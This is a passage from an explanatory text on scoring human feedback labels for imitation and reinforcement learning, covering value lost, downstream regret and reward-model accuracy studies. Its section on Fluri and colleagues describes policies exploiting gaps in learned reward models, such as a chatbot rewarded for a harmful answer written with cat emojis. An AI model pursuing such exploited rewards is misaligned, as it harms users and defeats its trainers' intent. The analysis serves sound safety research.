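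A state can have high stakes even when a large loss is unlikely there. The stakes in s2 are 40 points only because Wait is so bad. If nobody would say Wait there, the choice is between Left and Right, which differ by 1 point, and checking many labels from s2 wastes effort. A scorer with some earlier labels can look at the mistakes people make and check more labels from states where those mistakes lose a lot of value.

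Oversampling without the correction can be fine when the goal is to train a program rather than estimate its average error. To train a program that could turn, Codevilla and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from eight ranges of steering angle in most of their training runs, which gave sharp turns more weight. In one comparison, this balancing raised the share of successful trips in an unfamiliar town from 36 to 56 percent. Someone judging an annotator needs the average error, so they have to correct for the oversampling.

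That requires knowing how common the rare states are. Xu and colleagues recorded this when they searched for unusual traffic situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. In a trial of their method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 percent of that. The situations they wanted therefore make up about 0.03 percent of driving. Suppose a program loses 0.01 points per decision in ordinary driving and 30 points per decision in these situations. If decisions are spread evenly over the miles, the overall mean is

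0.9997 × 0.01 + 0.0003 × 30 ≈ 0.019

and almost half of it comes from 3 miles in every 10,000.

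## Checking the score against what the learner does

A label loses no value when its action is at least as good as every alternative. If a learner copies such labels exactly in a discounted task, the performance-difference lemma guarantees that they do no harm. But most learners fit a model to the labels and then act on the model, so they can make bad decisions even when no label loses value.

### Harm from labels that lose nothing

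Suppose a person names the best action in s1 of the running example ten times, saying Left nine times and Right once. Both actions are worth 90, so none of the labels loses anything. A learner that assumes people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β · r) has to explain why Left is nine times as common as Right. With β = 1, its best estimate is

r(Left) − r(Right) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The true difference is zero, so Left is still a best action in s1 and the error loses no value there. But if the learner applies the estimate that Left is worth 2.2 points more to other states, it will also choose Left in s2, where Right is better by 1 point.

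The false gap can come from chance or from habit. Someone who flips a coin between two tied actions will split ten labels nine to one or more unevenly about 2 percent of the time. More labels reduce this error but not the error from habit. If the person always says Left, the best estimate of the gap is infinite unless the learner limits it.

Another failure comes from averaging. A car heading for an obstacle can avoid it equally well by steering 30 degrees left or right, and half of the labels are for each direction. Many learners that output a number minimise the mean squared error, which is 30² = 900 for steering straight ahead and (0 + 60²)/2 = 1,800 for steering 30 degrees either way. Such a learner therefore drives into the obstacle. A learner that sorts the angles into ranges and picks the most common range would avoid the crash with the same labels.

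Labels can also trap an agent in a loop if delay isn't penalized. For example, suppose a corridor has four cells, A to D, with an exit beyond each end. Leaving by either exit earns 10 points, moving has no penalty, and γ = 1, so both directions have an action value of 10 in every cell. A person says "right" in B and "left" in C, perhaps with a different exit in mind each time. A learner that follows both labels walks back and forth between B and C forever and earns nothing. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because its proof relies on the remainder shrinking by a factor of γ at each step.

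With γ = 0.99, value lost does reveal the problem. From B, going left is worth 9.9 and going right 9.801, so each of the two labels loses 0.099. Over the endless walk, these losses add up to 0.099/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9 points, all the learner could have earned.

A match rate would mark some of the labels wrong in all three cases, but it doesn't measure whether the labels suit the learner. The averaging learner needs labels that agree with each other, so a person who always steers left when the reference action is to steer right teaches it perfectly well, despite a match rate of zero. The learner in s1 needs labels that vary, and a person who varies evenly between tied actions gives it the right answer.

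### Teachers who accept every optimal route

After people outperformed a simulated teacher in Pac-Man, Cederborg and colleagues suggested that feedback is better when it approves several winning routes. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) examined this directly in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*. Ten graduate students approved or rejected a program's moves on two small grids, each with two equally good routes to a goal. The routes on the *blocks* grid are mirror images, while one of the routes on the *pits* grid runs beside pits that end the attempt.

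In interviews afterwards, six students said they had preferred the safe route on the pits grid, and four said they had no preference. None reported a preference on the blocks grid. These interview answers may not match the labels the students gave.

The researchers then compared simulated teachers, none of which ever approves a bad move:

- The *accept-all* teacher approves every optimal move and rejects the rest.
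- The *single-policy* teacher approves one optimal move per state and rejects everything else, including moves that are just as good.
- The *single-path* teacher comments only on states along one route.
- The *adaptive* teacher starts out like the accept-all teacher, then increasingly favours the optimal moves that the learner has already made most often.

A longer paper from the same year, *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, gives the details. The learner gained 10 points at the goal and lost 10 in a pit. Each teacher had a 30 percent chance of commenting on a move it had an opinion about. The learner assumed that teachers make mistakes, so a single rejection only halved its estimate of the odds that the move was good.

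On the pits grid, learners did best with teachers that favoured the safe route, but even a single-policy teacher that favoured the risky route beat the accept-all teacher. Over 1,000 trials, the learner's average reward stopped differing significantly from the optimum at about episode 109 with the risky single-policy teacher and at about episode 177 with the accept-all teacher. The small pits grid has only one state with two optimal moves, so these two teachers disagree about a single move. The risky teacher rejected that move, which kept the learner from exploring much of the grid.

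The researchers also built ten-by-ten versions of both grids, with 57 states that have two optimal moves. On the wider blocks grid, the single-path teacher was the slowest, because a learner with so many optimal routes seldom stays on the one path that teacher comments on. The accept-all teacher was slightly ahead of the others. On the wider pits grid, teachers that favoured the safe route again beat the accept-all teacher. But when the learner started each episode in a random cell, the accept-all and adaptive teachers did best, because the learner had to know what to do everywhere.

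Neither the value-loss score nor the set-based score predicts how fast the learner learns. If a rejection loses value only when it rules out every best action, none of these teachers' labels loses any value. A set-based score that counts rejecting an acceptable move as an error would rank the accept-all teacher first, although the learner learned more slowly from that teacher on the pits grid.

The narrow teacher's advantage shows a limit of set-based scoring, but it doesn't justify going back to a single reference action. The experiments measured the speed of learning, and the advantage disappeared once the starting position varied. The simulated teachers also knew an optimal policy, whereas a person who rejects alternatives may reject the only good action. Still, accepting every good route isn't always better, which makes Cederborg and colleagues' explanation for Pac-Man less certain.

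### Measuring downstream regret

An experimenter can directly test how a set of labels affects a learner by training the learner on it. The experimenter trains identical copies of the learner with the same settings, one on each dataset, and measures the average return of each resulting policy without further help. Downstream regret is the best possible expected return minus this average. The datasets should contain the same number of labels, or the test will partly measure the effect of having more labels.

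The experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same labels can end differently. The number of repeats needed is calculated the same way as for rollouts, but each repeat requires training a learner from start to finish. The test also needs a trusted measure of return, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much training this check can take. Its main experiment trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 156 training runs. Even then, the "true" reward came from another reward model.

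The result of a downstream test also applies only to the learner it used. Shang and colleagues show this for policy gradient, the usual way to train language models on rewards, which makes answers more likely if they score above the model's current average. In one simulation, the best answer earns 1 point, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others lose a point. If the mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one at the start, the learner first settles on it and stays there for a long time. When the researchers gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, an error of 1.8 points, the learner went straight to the best answer. The smaller the best answer's initial chance, the longer the correct reward delayed the learner.

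A similar effect appeared when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. If the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work. So someone who approves a half-correct answer may judge its value correctly and still slow the learner down.

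Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve on ordinary accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to make those answers more common. It usually predicted the trained model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

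Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a closer relation. They trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. They measured how much of the improvement available under the "true" reward a language model achieved when it optimised a copy. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 when the copy picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they trained the language model with PPO, a policy gradient method. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

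These correlations provide little evidence about whether match rate or value lost is the better score. Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random, so comparisons with large gaps in value were as likely to be wrong as those with small gaps. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, they lose on average 10 percent of what reversing every label would lose, so match rate and value lost rank the datasets in the same order. To make the two scores differ, an experimenter would have to reverse the same number of labels in each dataset but choose pairs with small gaps in one and pairs with large gaps in another.

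No published study appears to have compared match rate, set-based score and value lost with downstream regret on the same human labels. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they measured the accuracy of reward models rather than of people. The case for value lost therefore rests on the performance-difference lemma and worked examples, not on a direct test of whether it predicts a learner's results better than the other two scores.

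Wen and colleagues did find that it matters which kind of prompt accuracy is measured on. When the reward model picked among answers to mathematics prompts, the outcome correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category. With PPO this pattern disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others. So a score measured on one kind of decision may predict little about the learner's behaviour on that same kind if training on other kinds changes that behaviour.

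### Small errors and large regret

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all of its data and still lead to a terrible policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can happen. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the training data, divided by the range of rewards. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

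Suppose the acceptable error is 1 percent, and a disastrous route makes up only 0.5 percent of the data. A reward model can then give every step of that route the highest possible reward and be right about everything else. Its average error is at most 0.5 percent, so it passes, but a policy that follows the disastrous route is optimal under this reward model. The mismatch is possible whenever some policy has high regret and the states and actions it visits make up a smaller share of the data than the acceptable error. If at least 100 high-regret policies have no state-action pair in common with one another, no way of collecting the data can rule out the mismatch at an acceptable error of 1 percent.

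A small enough error does guarantee low regret if every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing in the data. For regret below L, it is sufficient that

error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (share of the rarest combination) × L

The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the first two factors together are at most about 0.71. With a million combinations of state and action, the rarest makes up at most a millionth of the data. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the bound requires an average error of less than 0.00000007, even in the most favourable case. The bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

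In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. There are many ways to write a harmful answer, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, will hardly ever appear in the training data. The reward model may rate that version highly without noticeably increasing its average error. Language-model training usually penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but the proof still holds if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

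These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues call data unsafe if even one bad reward model would fit it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They acknowledge this and leave open how often training produces such a model in practice.

In the example of the disastrous route, every label may be correct. The average value lost and the share of labels outside the acceptable set would then both be zero. Checking the labels more carefully can't reveal the danger, because the problem is that some states have too few labels. A downstream test can reveal it if the trained policy takes the bad route during the test.

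### Training on value lost instead of matches

If some disagreements lose more value than others, a learner can take this into account during training, which matters when it can't get everything right. Suppose a learner can't distinguish s4 from s5 in the running example, so it has to choose the same action in both, and s4 comes up twice as often. Left matches the reference action two times out of three, so a learner trained on matches chooses Left and loses 85 points in every three decisions. A learner trained on value lost chooses Right and loses 2 points. If the learner could tell the states apart, both methods would lead to the same choices.

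*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) makes the same point with the example of a car near a cliff. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert equally, so a learner could achieve a high match rate by driving off the cliff at once. From then on the expert just goes straight, which is easy to imitate.

Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, collects the cost of actions instead. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and then tries some action, after which the expert takes over until the end. The total cost from that moment on is one training example. After each round, the learner chooses a new policy that would have had the lowest cost on all the examples so far. Once training has gone on long enough, the policy's total cost is at most

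expert's cost + T × ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the smallest average value lost per step, by the expert's values, that any policy available to the learner can achieve on the collected states. With 50 steps and ε = 0.02, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1 point.

The guarantee is weak if the learner can't perform as well as the expert, because AggreVaTe calculates the cost of each action as if the expert would take over afterwards. In Ross and Bagnell's example, which is much like the route beside the pit, the expert can safely drive a short road between cliffs. AggreVaTe may therefore teach the learner to take that road, and the learner may drive off the edge, although it could have driven a longer, safe road.

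*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) later made the method practical for larger learners by using policy gradients to adapt it to deep neural networks. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) used the performance-difference lemma to restate it as a reinforcement learning problem that penalizes each action by how much worse it is than the expert's own choice.

Recent methods also try to decide when to imitate a teacher at all. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), the teacher is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. When the learner copies a plausible but wrong action, it becomes more certain of that action and asks for help less often. One version of the method therefore weights each of the teacher's actions based on its estimated advantage. But the learner estimates this advantage from the rewards it has received. Early in training these estimates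 may be uninformative, so the weighting starts out much like plain imitation. The paper does not claim that the weighting reliably filters out the teacher's errors.

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the expert with the learner over blocks of steps instead of valuing single actions. Each controls some of the blocks, and the learner imitates the expert in the expert's blocks. The expert's share grows only while its blocks outperform the learner's by more than a set margin. Imitating a mediocre expert can hold the learner back, so the researchers adjust the strength of imitation for each task.

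Both of these methods judge the teacher using rewards from the environment, which people who teach only by feedback usually can't provide. A rough estimate may be enough, though. Ross and Bagnell point out that even a crude estimate of the cost, such as knowing that it is very high for driving off a cliff, may improve the learned policy.

### Qualities other than correctness

In their 2024 survey, Metz and colleagues suggest ways to evaluate each of their seven qualities of feedback, and most of these don't require a reference action.

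| Quality | Meaning | Ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | People can say what they mean | Ask how satisfied they are, or see which type of feedback they choose |
| Ease | Feedback takes little time and effort | Ratings of mental effort, response times over a session |
| Definiteness | The uncertainty of an answer is known | Let people state their confidence and record it |
| Context independence | Circumstances don't change the answer | Record the learner's policy, earlier answers and the interface |
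| Precision | Repeated answers agree | Ask the same question several times |
| Unbiasedness | Errors don't lean in one direction | Compare answers with a reference set |
| Informativeness | The answer improves the learner's model | Drop in the model's uncertainty, learning curves, coverage of states |

Some of these measurements would reveal the problems that value lost misses. Asking the same question several times would show that people sometimes steer left and sometimes right. The experimenter can then ask everyone to pass on the same side, or use a learner that can represent both answers. Coverage would show which parts of a task have few labels, and so where a reward model could be most wrong.

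The habit of saying Left in s1 is harder to find because a comparison with the true values shows no error. A scorer can look for it by counting how often a person names each of several tied actions. If the counts are very uneven over many states, a learner that treats choices as evidence of reward will need either a correction or feedback that marks tied actions as "equal".

Metz and colleagues expect some types of feedback to vary more than others, which affects how precision scores should be read. People giving demonstrations choose from a vast number of possible behaviours, so two careful demonstrations of the same task may look very different. Comparisons of behaviour that people have watched are likely to be the most consistent. A low precision score for demonstrations may therefore reflect this freedom of choice, and it is fairer to compare annotators who gave the same type of label.
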